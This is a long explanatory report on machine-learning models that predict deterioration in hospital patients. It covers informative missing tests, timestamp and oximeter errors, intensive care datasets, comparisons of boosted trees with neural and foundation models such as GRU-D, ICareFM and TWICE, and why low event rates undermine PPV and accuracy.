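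Triggers make missingness informative, because whether and when staff measured something is evidence about the patient. In the data from Sim and colleagues, more than 80% of patients without an event had no lactate result, compared with 7% of patients with an event. Part of this contrast comes from the mix of patients, since about 64% of the stays were in obstetrics and gynaecology, where few patients deteriorate. *Clinical Context Is More Important than Data Quantity*, a further study of the same score, found that patients with more chronic illness had more tests overall. Among patients who deteriorated, however, the gaps were similar regardless of how much chronic illness they had, which suggests that staff were responding to the acute problem.

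Even for routine vital signs, the timing of checks is informative. Nurses check patients with higher NEWS totals more often, so a model given only the times of the checks could roughly estimate the score.

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) argue that when nobody orders a lactate test, the value is undefined rather than missing, because there was no blood sample and so no result. If an analyst enters a placeholder such as −1, the column shows exactly which patients had the test ordered. They prove that if the decision to order the test depends on the patient's actual lactate, analysts cannot work out from the records how lactate is distributed among untested patients. Without further assumptions, no statistical method can then determine how much of the column's predictive power comes from the patient's physiology and how much from the staff's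 decision.

Comparing hospitals doesn't separate patients' biology from clinicians' decisions to order tests. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, outcome rates for patients with the same model inputs differed by 9.6 percentage points between two sites with identical biology. Testing every patient would remove the ordering decision and, under some conditions, make the separation possible.

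### Timing against results in Boston

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the timing of laboratory tests predicts survival. They studied 272 common tests and 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. For each test, they picked one result per patient at random and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years after that year ended. All their models included age, sex and race. Some added the test result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Others added only the hour and day of the week of the test and, for patients who had taken it before, the time since the previous one.

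Having a test on record, whatever its result, was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Tested patients were usually more likely to die, but they were less likely to die for 22 tests, including cholesterol and others that doctors order at routine check-ups. Agniel and colleagues also compared the timing of tests with their results and found that timing predicted survival better for 118 of 174 tests (68%). The 174 exclude tests for which neither timing nor results improved on predictions from age, sex and race.

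Patients with abnormal white blood cell counts can have higher survival than patients with normal ones, depending on when the test was taken. Survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, but 93.0% among those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% among those with a high one. Doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am for people who are well. The difference was larger when patients were grouped by the time since their previous test. Survival was 78.9% after a normal count taken within a day of the previous one, but 97.4% after a low count and 95.3% after a high one if at least a year had passed.

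These figures don't transfer directly to a deterioration score. The study mixed hospital inpatients with people visiting clinics, and a test at 4 am mostly indicates that the patient was an inpatient. Differences in setting explained some but not all of the effect of the hour. The outcome was also years away, and each model used a single type of test. For lactate, troponin (a marker of heart damage) and several measures of oxygen and acidity in arterial blood, the result was a better predictor than the timing. Doctors order these tests when they suspect acute illness, which makes them more relevant to a ward score.

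Later work in intensive care also supports the use of masks. *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles* found that the presence of a laboratory test was more useful than its value for predicting death within 30 days, and that adding masks noticeably improved the models. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which predicted bloodstream infections linked to central venous lines, found that masks generally did better than the alternatives and needed the least computing time to prepare the data.

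Researchers who overlook the pattern of measurement can mistake it for a biological effect. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes an apparent 24-hour rhythm in critically ill patients' recorded blood glucose. At least part of the rhythm arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

### When a hospital changes its testing routine

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate, and that doctors order a lactate test for 40 of them and for 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 patients tested, 40 (30%) deteriorate, so a model learns to associate the order with high risk. If the hospital then starts testing everyone on admission, only 5% of tested patients deteriorate, and a model that relies on the order alone overstates their risk sixfold. If a shortage of test kits instead reduced orders, the model would underestimate the risk of some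 sick patients.

Testing habits can change substantially over time. *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* compared an earlier group of patients, used to build models, with a later group used to test them. The share of patients with no result for ferritin, a marker of inflammation, rose from 7.1% to 17.4%. The share with no result for D-dimer, a marker of clotting, fell from 40.8% to 27.5%, perhaps because doctors had become more worried about clots. Because the models needed complete data, the hospital's own model could not give a prediction for 27% of the later patients.

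A change in paperwork rules can make a record less informative about the patient. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* gives the example of nurses who must tick a box for every routine check as part of their job evaluations. The box then no longer separates patients who worried the nurse from the rest. Staff might also change their behaviour once they know that ordering a test raises a patient's risk score, which *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* mentions as a hypothetical risk.

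Even without masks to mark missing values, a model can learn that a particular filled-in value means "not measured". If every untested patient has a lactate of exactly 1.0, for example, that number works as a mask. *MIASurviveMTP*, a model of survival after massive blood transfusion, was built without masks as a precaution. As a check on whether this was enough, missing heights, weights and temperatures were refilled with random values. Accuracy fell slightly, which suggests that the original model had picked up some information about which values were missing.

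Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, tested this directly on 31,692 intensive care patients from one Boston hospital. They trained models on patients admitted on weekdays and evaluated them on weekend admissions, when staff ordered fewer tests for patients who went on to do well. They compared these models with ones trained on weekend patients, using the C-index, a counterpart of AUROC for survival models. The C-index differed between the weekday-trained and weekend-trained versions by 0.015 for models that used hourly resampling, 0.017 for those that used counts of tests and 0.011 for those that used masks and time since the last test. The difference was also 0.011 for a new model that learned to predict the next test and its timing as well as survival.

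Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that ignoring the testing pattern makes models less portable. But the standard deviations of these differences were around 0.01, so we can't confidently rank the methods from this experiment. A weekend in the same hospital is also a mild change compared with a new testing policy or a new hospital. The results still weaken the assumption that discarding the pattern makes a model safer to use in a new setting.

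### Missing results when doctors suspect sepsis

Missing laboratory results can delay the recognition of organ failure as well as distort a model. In *The impact of laboratory data missingness on sepsis diagnosis timeliness*, Lam, Boussina and colleagues (2024) studied 5,985 patients who met the SEP-1 definition of sepsis at two University of California San Diego hospitals. The definition uses five laboratory measures of organ failure, including lactate and creatinine (a measure of kidney function). For each patient, the researchers counted how many of the five had no result in the six hours before doctors first suspected sepsis. They used blood cultures and antibiotics to date that suspicion.

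| | Emergency department | Wards | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4,144 | 678 | 1,163 |
| Organ failure recorded only after suspicion | 48.7% | 30.8% | 14.4% |
| Median delay in those patients | 1.7 hours | 6.8 hours | 6.0 hours |
| Tests missing in those patients (mean, of 5) | 4.23 | 4.04 | 3.98 |
| Tests missing in the other patients (mean, of 5) | 2.83 | 3.38 | 3.19 |

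Even patients whose organ failure was detected earlier were missing more than half of the tests on average. When a model runs just before doctors suspect a problem, most of its laboratory values are therefore filled in rather than measured.

The delays are harder to interpret because some patients probably had failing organs that nobody had tested, while others developed organ failure later, and the two groups can't be told apart from the records. When Lam and colleagues counted only the results that had contributed to the finding of organ failure, lactate was the only test on the wards still missing significantly more often in the late group. They suggest that earlier testing could bring earlier treatment, but they didn't try it. Five of the six authors founded or work for a company that sells decision-support software, and the team plans an alert system that can order such tests itself.

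The same gaps affect Sepsis-3 training labels, since the software treats an unmeasured organ as healthy. If a patient's kidneys fail at 14:00 and the laboratory first measures creatinine at 20:00, the label marks organ dysfunction as starting at 20:00. A model that raised its score at 15:00 would get credit for a five-hour warning, even though the kidneys had already failed.

### Wrong times and false readings

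A laboratory result has at least two times, when staff drew the blood and when the result became available. The first lactate in the table was drawn at 16:40. Suppose the laboratory reports it at 17:25. If the database files it under 16:40, a prediction made at 17:00 in the training data uses a result that would not be available in live use until 25 minutes later. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff routinely draw blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds three to four hours later. An error in the timestamps could therefore affect many of a ward's patients at once.

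Vital signs can also be entered late. If the nurse takes the pulse of 112 at 16:00 but is busy with the patient until 17:10, and then enters it with the time set back to 16:00, the finished record shows no delay. A live model running at 16:30 would still have had the pulse of 92 from noon. To reproduce this in a test, developers need to know when each entry reached the record, and must withhold anything that arrived after the prediction. Running the model silently on live data, as Mass General Brigham did with the Epic Sepsis Model, avoids the problem. Few studies measure how much these delays affect accuracy.

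Sensors also introduce errors. A loose finger clip can show an oxygen saturation of 84% in a patient whose true value is 96%. Unlike a blood pressure of 11, a saturation of 84% is possible, so a plausibility rule won't remove it. If readings are taken every five minutes and one of the twelve in an hour has this error, the hourly mean falls to 95%, the median stays at 96% and the minimum falls to 84%. Using the minimum therefore gives a model a false sign of danger, but using the median may hide a real, brief fall.

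### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter uses a finger clip to estimate oxygen saturation from light that passes through the skin. MedTech Dive reports that studies comparing its readings with arterial blood samples found that it might miss low oxygen in people with darker skin. The first such findings are nearly 40 years old, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*.

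Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 91% but the oximeter reads 94%. NEWS then gives the patient 1 point instead of 3, which can be enough to keep the total below an alert threshold. None of the methods in the lactate example would correct this error, because the reading is present, recent and plausible. If developers also use the oximeter to define respiratory failure, the label contains the same error as the input, and testing the model against that label would not reveal the error. Checking accuracy by patient group helps only if the outcome is measured by something other than the oximeter.

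In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review describes a *JAMA* analysis of the summaries that the agency releases when it clears a device. Only 25% of summaries released since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, compared with 4.1% before the recommendation. A manufacturer may have done the tests without mentioning them, but a hospital choosing a device could not tell this from the summary.

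The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes stronger recommendations for medical devices, but doesn't cover the wellness oximeters that many pharmacies sell. Some oximeters already on the market may meet the new criteria without major changes, and the FDA intends to review updated labels for these within 30 days. But the recommendations are non-binding and not yet final. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the agency put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year, which covers documents it will publish only if resources permit. Even if devices improved, the records used to train models would still contain the old readings.

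### MIMIC, eICU and HiRID

Much of the published research relies on a few public intensive care datasets, which contain few of the four-hourly ward observations that a score like NEWS uses.

MIMIC's data come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Jeanselme and colleagues used its third version, MIMIC-III, which covers 2001 to 2012. To protect patients, its curators shifted the dates but kept the day of the week, so researchers can compare weekdays with weekends but can't follow how practice changed from year to year. *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark* (2021) notes that MIMIC-III's vital signs are recorded at most once an hour, so a ten-minute fall in blood pressure may not be recorded.

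The eICU database covers more than 200,000 stays at many American hospitals, so researchers can test a model on hospitals that were not in its training data. Its public version has coarser timing and fewer kinds of data than HiRID or MIMIC. HiRID, from Bern in Switzerland, has the finest time resolution of the three but, like MIMIC, comes from a single hospital.

Burger and colleagues combined these with other datasets from the United States, Europe and China, for a total of more than 600,000 stays and nearly a billion data points. The hospitals had recorded the same things in different formats, so the team wrote rules by hand to match each variable. They included drug doses, which earlier collections had mostly left out, although some researchers had found that drug doses made predictions worse. When they plotted the processed data, the points still clustered by hospital.

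## Models that turn a patient's record into a risk score

Once developers have cleaned and aligned the records, they need a formula that turns them into a number. Most of the models below end with the same step. They combine their inputs into a single value *z*, which can be any number, and convert it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a risk of 50%, −3 gives 4.7% and −6 gives 0.25%. The models differ in how they compute *z* from the record. The example is again the ward patient from the previous section, who had pulses of 84, 92, 112 and 104 over 12 hours, usable systolic pressures of 126, 118 and 108, and lactates of 3.6 and 2.4.

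### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a model uses only the latest pulse and the latest lactate:

z = −6 + 0.03 × (pulse − 80) + 0.5 × lactate

With the pulse at 112 and the lactate at 3.6, *z* is −3.24 and the risk is 3.8%. For someone with a pulse of 84 and a lactate of 1.0, *z* is −5.38 and the risk is 0.5%. Anyone can check such a formula by hand and see how much each input contributed, but the formula is rigid. With these weights, a pulse of 40 lowers the risk, although a very slow pulse can be dangerous, and a lactate of 3.6 adds the same 1.8 to *z* whether the blood pressure is normal or falling sharply. Developers can add terms for such cases if they anticipate them.

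A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the highest respiratory rate in the past day was above 24 and, if so, whether the lowest systolic pressure was below 100. Each final group has its own number, which the model adds to *z*. A tree can therefore separate very slow pulses from normal ones, or give a high lactate more weight when the pressure is low, without anyone specifying these rules in advance.

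Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model adds only part of each tree's correction, so that no single tree dominates. Nie, Wu and Kuo (2026), in *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations*, used 100 trees with at most five tests in a row and added a tenth of each correction. Common boosting programs also accept missing values. When a tree tests lactate, for example, they send patients with no result down whichever branch fits the training data better.

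Neither method accepts a series of arbitrary length, so developers first reduce the series to a fixed set of summary features. Nie and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of each variable's readings, and the mean and standard deviation of the changes from one reading to the next. For the example patient's pulse, these four features are 98, 10.8, +6.7 and 11.5. The mean change is the last pulse minus the first, divided by the three steps between them, so the middle readings don't affect it. The features also leave out when the readings were taken, so the same four pulses give the same features whether they were taken over 12 hours or 12 minutes.

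### How eCARTv5 works

Churpek and colleagues built eCARTv5, the boosted-tree ward score that the FDA has cleared, from 901,491 admissions to Illinois hospitals. Its inputs include age, body mass index, vital signs, laboratory results, the time of day and nursing assessments such as the Braden scale, which rates the risk of pressure sores. The software carries old values forward, except that it discards lactate and blood gas results after 24 hours, because they change quickly and doctors tend to order them only for patients who are getting worse. If there is no earlier value, the input stays empty.

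For training, the team cut each stay into 8-hour blocks. The inputs were the values at the start of a block, and the label was 1 if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care before the block ended, and 0 otherwise. Nurses measure the sickest patients more often, so without the blocks these patients would have supplied far more examples than the others. Nearly all blocks were labelled 0, so the team discarded some of these at random until half of the remaining blocks were labelled 1.

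Balancing the data in this way inflates the model's raw probabilities. If 1% of blocks in the original data are positive, balancing multiplies the odds of an event by 99, so a raw output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 1%, and 90% corresponds to 8.3%. Churpek and colleagues convert the output to a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage risk either. Only 14.2% of scores at or above the high-risk threshold of 97 preceded deterioration within 24 hours.

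In live use, the software recalculates the score whenever a new entry is added to the record. The most influential inputs are the highest respiratory rate in the past 24 hours, the concentration of oxygen the patient is receiving, the lowest systolic pressure in the past 24 hours and the heart rate. NEWS covers the same four signs but uses only the latest reading of each.

An earlier version, eCARTv2, used logistic regression. Across 1.8 million admissions its AUROC was 0.775, only slightly above NEWS at 0.766, while eCARTv5 reached 0.834. The two versions probably also differ in their inputs and training data, so the trees may not explain the whole gain. Churpek and colleagues write that eCARTv5 ranked patients best in every hospital, but in their table the logistic version is slightly ahead in the largest of the three health systems, at 0.812 to 0.807. In later data from the same system,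 eCARTv5 led by 0.817 to 0.774, so the odd result may be a mistake.

### GRU-D and values that fade

Summary features limit in advance what a model can take from a series. A recurrent network instead processes the record row by row and updates a hidden state, a list of numbers that acts as its memory of the patient so far. In a common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the network uses each new row and the old state to compute a candidate state, then mixes the two:

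new state = (1 − u) × old state + u × candidate

The network also uses the row and the old state to compute a gate, *u*, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old state the candidate replaces. An unremarkable row can leave the state almost unchanged, and an alarming one can largely overwrite it. A second gate controls how much of the old state is used to compute the candidate.

A plain GRU needs a value in every cell and takes no account of the time between rows. GRU-D, which Che and colleagues published in 2018, deals with both problems by letting old information fade. It replaces a missing value with a mixture of the patient's last value and the average in the training data:

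filled value = g × last value + (1 − g) × mean

g = exp(−max(0, w × d + b))

Here *d* is the time since the last measurement of that variable, and the network learns *w* and *b*. The maximum in the formula keeps *g* from rising above 1. With *w* = 0.1155 per hour and *b* = 0, *g* falls to 0.5 after six hours. If the last lactate was 4.0 and the mean is 1.5, the filled value is then 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75.

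| Hours since last lactate | g | Filled value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 0.06 | 1.7 |

Fixing *g* at 1 carries the last value forward, and fixing it at 0 fills in the mean. GRU-D can use any value in between, and a different one for each variable, so the last creatinine measurement might lose influence over days and the last lactate measurement over hours.

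The hidden state fades in the same way. Suppose one number in it is 0.8 and a long gap in the chart halves it to 0.4. If *u* is 0.25 and the candidate is 1.0, the new number is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.55. Without the fading, it would be 0.85. GRU-D also receives the mask and the time since each variable's last measurement, so it can directly use information about when each variable was measured. A final layer converts the hidden state into *z*.

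GRU-D moves missing values towards the mean over time, which can be wrong for a particular patient. If someone in shock has had no second lactate test, their true lactate may be rising while the filled-in value falls. Joshi and Hauskrecht (2025), in *Still Competitive*, point out that GRU-D can carry such errors into later time steps. Their own network, GRUwE, enters a zero and a mask wherever a value is missing and decays only the hidden state.

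### Triplets, attention and continuous time

STraTS, which Tipirneni and Reddy published in 2022, represents each measurement as a triplet of time, variable and value, such as (19:10, lactate, 2.4), instead of arranging measurements in rows. The example patient's chart becomes nine triplets, whereas hourly binning gave 39 cells, 30 of them empty. The network converts each triplet into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes all three parts.

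An attention layer then replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the set. The network computes a relevance score for every pair of triplets and turns the scores into weights with exponentials, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When it updates the second lactate, a trained network might give the largest weight to the first lactate, because the fall from 3.6 to 2.4 matters more than either value alone. After several such layers, the network pools the vectors into one and computes *z*.

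This approach doesn't require filling in missing values, and it keeps the exact measurement times. But the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of measurements, so nine triplets make 81 pairs and 10,000 make 100 million. *PULSE-ICU* (Jang, Yoon and Lee, 2025) handles long intensive care stays with a variant that restricts most comparisons to nearby events. In live use, as Joshi and Hauskrecht note, attention models typically have to reprocess past measurements whenever a new one arrives, while a recurrent network needs only its current state and the new reading.

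Another family of models treats the patient's hidden state as changing continuously. In a latent ordinary differential equation model, a neural network gives the state's rate of change, and a numerical solver uses that rate to compute the state at the time of prediction. Between readings the state can rise or oscillate, whereas in GRU-D it can only decay. This seems closer to how a body behaves. In the simplest version, the initial state determines all later states, so some later designs correct the state at each new reading. The solver also makes training and prediction require more computation.

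### Simple and deep models on the same data

Nie and colleagues tested how much of this machinery is necessary. They gave their four summary statistics to simple classifiers and compared the results with those of deep networks on four benchmarks. One benchmark concerns physical activities recorded by motion sensors and has little to do with hospital patients. The other three come from intensive care: sepsis in 40,336 records, death in hospital in 11,988, and death in hospital again in 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III. Nie and colleagues report the best results on all four. Their figures for the first two clinical benchmarks include these:

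| Model | Sepsis: AUROC | Sepsis: AUPRC | Death: AUROC | Death: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on summaries | 0.795 | 0.280 | 0.843 | 0.500 |
| Boosted trees on summaries | 0.900 | 0.548 | 0.857 | 0.523 |
| GRU-D | 0.839 | 0.469 | 0.819 | 0.461 |
| Transformer (attention network) | 0.807 | 0.427 | 0.833 | 0.479 |
| ViTST | 0.892 | 0.531 | 0.851 | 0.511 |

ViTST, the best of the deep networks, draws the measurements as line graphs and classifies the pictures. The trees beat it by less than the spread between its repeated runs, and Nie and colleagues took the deep networks' scores from the ViTST paper instead of retraining the networks on their own splits of the data. The result is therefore safer to read as a tie than as a win for the trees. Even a tie weakens the case for the more elaborate designs, because the trees had only four numbers per variable and no information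 about time.

Nie and colleagues attribute the result more to the features than to the classifier. Their numbers for predicting death support this, since logistic regression came close to ViTST. But for sepsis, logistic regression on the same features had the lowest AUROC of any method they list, so the trees must have contributed a lot.

The sepsis benchmark is also a poor test of early warning. The original challenge was to predict when sepsis would begin. Nie and colleagues, following earlier papers, instead classify each whole record by whether sepsis occurs anywhere in it, so the inputs can include measurements from after the onset. Boosted trees given only the pattern of missing values reached an AUROC of 0.942, higher than any model in the table. Doctors' testing habits explain part of this result. The pattern probably also reveals how long each record is, which isn't available when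 a model makes predictions in real time.

Joshi and Hauskrecht compared GRUwE, a recurrent network, with newer attention, graph and differential-equation models. GRUwE beat the previous best results on two datasets for predicting the next measurement and had the best overall rank for predicting the next event. These tasks differ from predicting deterioration, and a network that forecasts the next pulse well may still be bad at ranking patients by their risk of death. But the comparison weakens the assumption that each newer type of network improves on the last.

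*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) found that a larger network did better. The study used the first 48 hours of 57,078 diabetes-related admissions to predict six complications over the following 12 days. Its software first converts measurements into intervals, such as "high glucose from 10:00 to 16:00", and an attention network then processes the start and end of each interval.

| Model | Adjustable weights | AUPRC | AUROC |
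|---|---|---|---|
| INTERVenE encoder | 1,850,000 | 0.672 | 0.901 |
| STraTS, trained from scratch | 86,500 | 0.627 | 0.895 |
| STraTS, pretrained | 92,700 | 0.610 | 0.890 |
| GRU-D | 47,900 | 0.621 | 0.890 |

The encoder has about 21 times as many weights as the best STraTS version, but Oded and Shahar found that a compact version of the encoder kept its advantage in AUPRC. The durations seem to matter more, since the AUPRC fell to 0.593 when they shortened every interval to one second. Replacing the medical definitions of "high" and "low" with simple statistical bands made little difference.

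The task suits the method because four of the six complications are high or low glucose, which the intervals describe almost directly. But the encoder also did better on kidney injury and death, which are less closely tied to the glucose intervals. A more serious limitation is that Oded and Shahar did not include boosted trees. A feature such as "hours with high glucose" would give trees much of the same information, and the study does not show whether the network would still have done better.

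Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) made that comparison on a large scale in *TWICE*. They trained 144 combinations of model and inputs on intensive care records from Mass General Brigham and tested them on 19 tasks, most of them predicting events within the next 24 hours. Boosted trees using summaries of the previous 24 hours had the highest mean AUROC, 0.834, compared with 0.782 for the best sequence network. Lyu and colleagues were developing an alternative to boosted trees, so they had little reason to favour the trees, but they may also have had little reason to spend long tuning the sequence networks.

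A likely explanation is that much of the signal lies in recent values and crude trends, which summaries preserve. Deteriorations are also rare, so a network with many weights has few positive cases for learning subtler patterns. Lyu and colleagues cite a benchmark across five intensive care databases in which the choice of dataset, patients and data preparation often mattered more than the choice of model. A hospital with plenty of its own labelled data would do well to start with boosted trees and adopt a network only if it performs better.

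### Adding clinical notes

Notes contain information missing from the tables of measurements, such as that a patient looks grey or that the surgeon is worried about a leak. A language model can convert each note into a vector, which the risk model can combine with its representation of the vital signs and laboratory results before computing *z*. Notes could help most in the hours before the vital signs change.

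To measure how much the text of clinical notes improves predictions, researchers would need to run the same model with and without the text on the same patients, giving it each note only after staff had filed it. Comparisons between whole systems don't isolate this improvement. For example, *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events* (2025) compares tree-based models on summary statistics, neural networks on raw sequences, and language models on both records and text. But the language models weren't trained for the task, so any difference in accuracy between them and the other models reflects both the text and the lack of training.

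The structured record also contains some of the information a note would add. Lyu and colleagues gave their model the type and time of each note but not the text, and an unscheduled note at 3 am suggests that the patient is in trouble. Notes also record what clinicians already suspect, so they may be less useful at the bedside than in a retrospective test.

### ICareFM and training on pooled records

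Most models above start from random weights and learn from the labelled outcomes of one hospital or database. A pretrained model first learns from a task that needs no extra labels. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (Burger, Chopard and colleagues, 2026) presents ICareFM, the most ambitious example for intensive care time series. A foundation model is pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. ICareFM builds on the merged dataset from the team's 2024 paper and uses 650,000 stays, totalling more than 4,000 patient-years, or a little over two days per stay.

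Its training target is the time until an event. Lyu and colleagues describe ICareFM as predicting when a patient will cross physiological thresholds. The example patient's chart supplies such targets at 12:00, here with thresholds chosen for illustration:

| Threshold | First crossing in the chart | Target at 12:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse above 110 | 16:00 | 4 hours |
| Lactate above 2.0 | 16:40 | 4 hours 40 minutes |
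| Systolic pressure below 100 | None by 20:00 | More than 8 hours |

Changing the starting time or the threshold gives a new target, so one stay can supply thousands of targets without manual labelling. The blood pressure target is censored because the chart ends before blood pressure crosses the threshold. *MOTOR*, an earlier model for general hospital records and insurance claims, also used time-to-event pretraining. According to *Self-Supervised Time-to-Event Modeling with Structured Medical Records*, this was partly because the method handles censoring naturally.

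The standard penalty in this kind of training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If the model estimates a hazard of 10% in every hour, a crossing in the fourth hour has a probability of 0.9³ × 0.1, or 7.3%, and eight hours without a crossing have a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43%. A higher hazard would reduce the penalty for the pulse target and increase it for the blood pressure target. The model can reduce both penalties only by distinguishing the two situations. The lactate target, like sepsis labels, depends on when staff took the measurement, so a model pretrained on such targets learns testing habits as well as physiology.

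Definitions of organ failure consist largely of thresholds like these, so a model trained this way could estimate the risk of a condition without labelled examples of it. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* reports that ICareFM made such predictions, known as zero-shot, transferred to hospitals outside the training data, and consistently outperformed conventional machine learning and earlier foundation models.

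Moritz Fuchs, one of ICareFM's developers, described a further test in an August 2026 seminar talk at the Medical University of Vienna (CAIM, 2026). By then the team had assembled 1.1 million stays from 16 intensive care and emergency datasets. The test measured "local patient equivalence", the number of labelled patients a hospital would need to train its own model to match ICareFM's accuracy.

At the Robert Bosch hospital in Stuttgart, an adapted ICareFM outperformed local models trained on more than 60,000 stays. An intensive care unit with 1,500 stays a year would need 40 years to collect that many. The adaptation presumably used some of the hospital's own data, so the result doesn't mean that ICareFM would do as well without adaptation. The model's developers also made the comparison themselves, and outside researchers can't easily repeat it while the team is still preparing its merged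 dataset for release.

### Few local patients and unfamiliar hospitals

Other groups have found the same advantage where data are scarce. In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther pretrained an attention network on pooled intensive care records, then adapted it to predict deaths in a dataset not used in pretraining. The pretrained network outperformed models trained only on the new dataset, particularly when there were around 10,000 training examples.

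With more local data the benefit shrinks. *SLICES* (2026) compares an attention network trained from scratch with pretrained versions of the kind that learn by filling in hidden parts of the record. The AUPRCs were:

| Database and outcome | From scratch | Pretrained on the same database | Pretrained on the other database |
|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, death within 24 hours | 0.351 | 0.377 | 0.372 |
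| eICU, death in hospital | 0.474 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| eICU, acute kidney injury | 0.554 | 0.519 | 0.532 |
| MIMIC-IV, death within 24 hours | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.447 |
| MIMIC-IV, death in hospital | 0.565 | 0.579 | 0.572 |

Pretraining modestly improved predictions of death in eICU, barely improved predictions of early death in MIMIC-IV, and worsened predictions of kidney injury in eICU. For deaths in eICU, pretraining on the other database's records helped nearly as much as pretraining on eICU's own, which is encouraging for a hospital that has to rely on other hospitals' data.

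TWICE, the model that Lyu and colleagues compared with the boosted trees, estimates risk by simulating how a patient's record might continue. They converted the records of 127,332 patients into sequences of tokens, which are discrete symbols for each event, its value and the time until the next event. They then trained a network with 79 million weights to predict the next token. The software has the network continue a patient's record 50 times and counts how many of these simulated futures contain the event. If the patient starts mechanical ventilation in 20 of the 50, the estimated risk is 40%. Futures that end before showing whether the event happens are left out of the calculation.

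TWICE had a mean AUROC of 0.836 on the 19 tasks, about the same as the trees' 0.834, even though only the trees were trained on labels for these tasks. TWICE was better at predicting new ventilation, low blood pressure and discharge from intensive care. The trees were better at predicting death and acute kidney injury, and their probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely. These results apply only to patients still in intensive care after 24 hours.

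The number of simulated futures limits how finely the model can estimate risk. With 50 futures, the estimate moves in steps of at least 2 percentage points, and if the true risk is 1%, there is a 61% chance that no future contains the event. This would be a bigger problem on a ward, where most patients are at low risk at any given moment. Running more and longer simulations helps, and it can matter as much as the size of the network. When Lyu and colleagues went from 20 short futures to 50 longer ones, a version with 11.7 million weights improved from 0.771 to 0.803 and scored higher than a version almost seven times its size that used the 20 short futures. Simulation takes much more computation than trees, which need only one pass through the patient's summary features.

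The strongest evidence for TWICE comes from hospitals outside its training data. Lyu and colleagues applied both models to two public databases without retraining and compared them on 17 of the tasks.

| Mean AUROC on 17 tasks | Boosted trees | TWICE |
|---|---|---|
| Mass General Brigham | 0.829 | 0.830 |
| MIMIC-IV, one Boston hospital | 0.741 | 0.737 |
| eICU, 133 American hospitals | 0.734 | 0.763 |

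Both models lost a good deal of accuracy, partly because some kinds of data had no counterpart in the new databases. TWICE lost less accuracy than the other model in eICU, which covers a wider variety of hospitals, but not in MIMIC-IV. Pretraining may therefore help a model work at new hospitals, but the model still needs local testing.

Training on more patients could widen the advantage. Lyu and colleagues describe CoMET, a similar model trained on 118 million patients from 310 health systems, which generally matched or beat supervised models on 78 tasks. Hospitals that can't share records can still train models together while each keeps its own records on site. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* describes three American health systems that did this with 122,251 intensive care stays. The shared models retained most of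 the performance of a model trained on the pooled data.

In *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, Moffett and Weissman (2026) accept that foundation models could be more accurate and transfer better between hospitals, but argue that these gains would not remove the main obstacles to bedside use. Researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for intensive care, but hospitals have adopted only a handful, and even fewer have gone through rigorous clinical trials.

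## Measuring the accuracy of risk scores and alerts

Any model's PPV depends on how common deterioration is, as it did for NEWS at Yale. The table shows how low PPV can fall for 10,000 predictions from a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Predictions followed by an event | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 40 | 995 | 4% |

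To reach a PPV of 50% at the lower event rate, the model could make at most 40 false positives, which would require a specificity of 99.6%.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, can be high even when a model misses almost every patient who deteriorates. Albouq and Aslam (2026), in *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, trained a neural network to predict an intensive care patient's next daily SOFA score from the previous three days. They checked how well it predicted rises of at least 2 points. Of 4,914 test sequences, 733 ended in such a rise, and the network predicted 19 of them. It was also right about 4,147 of the 4,181 sequences without such a rise, so its accuracy was 84.8%, slightly below the 85.1% it would have scored by never predicting one.

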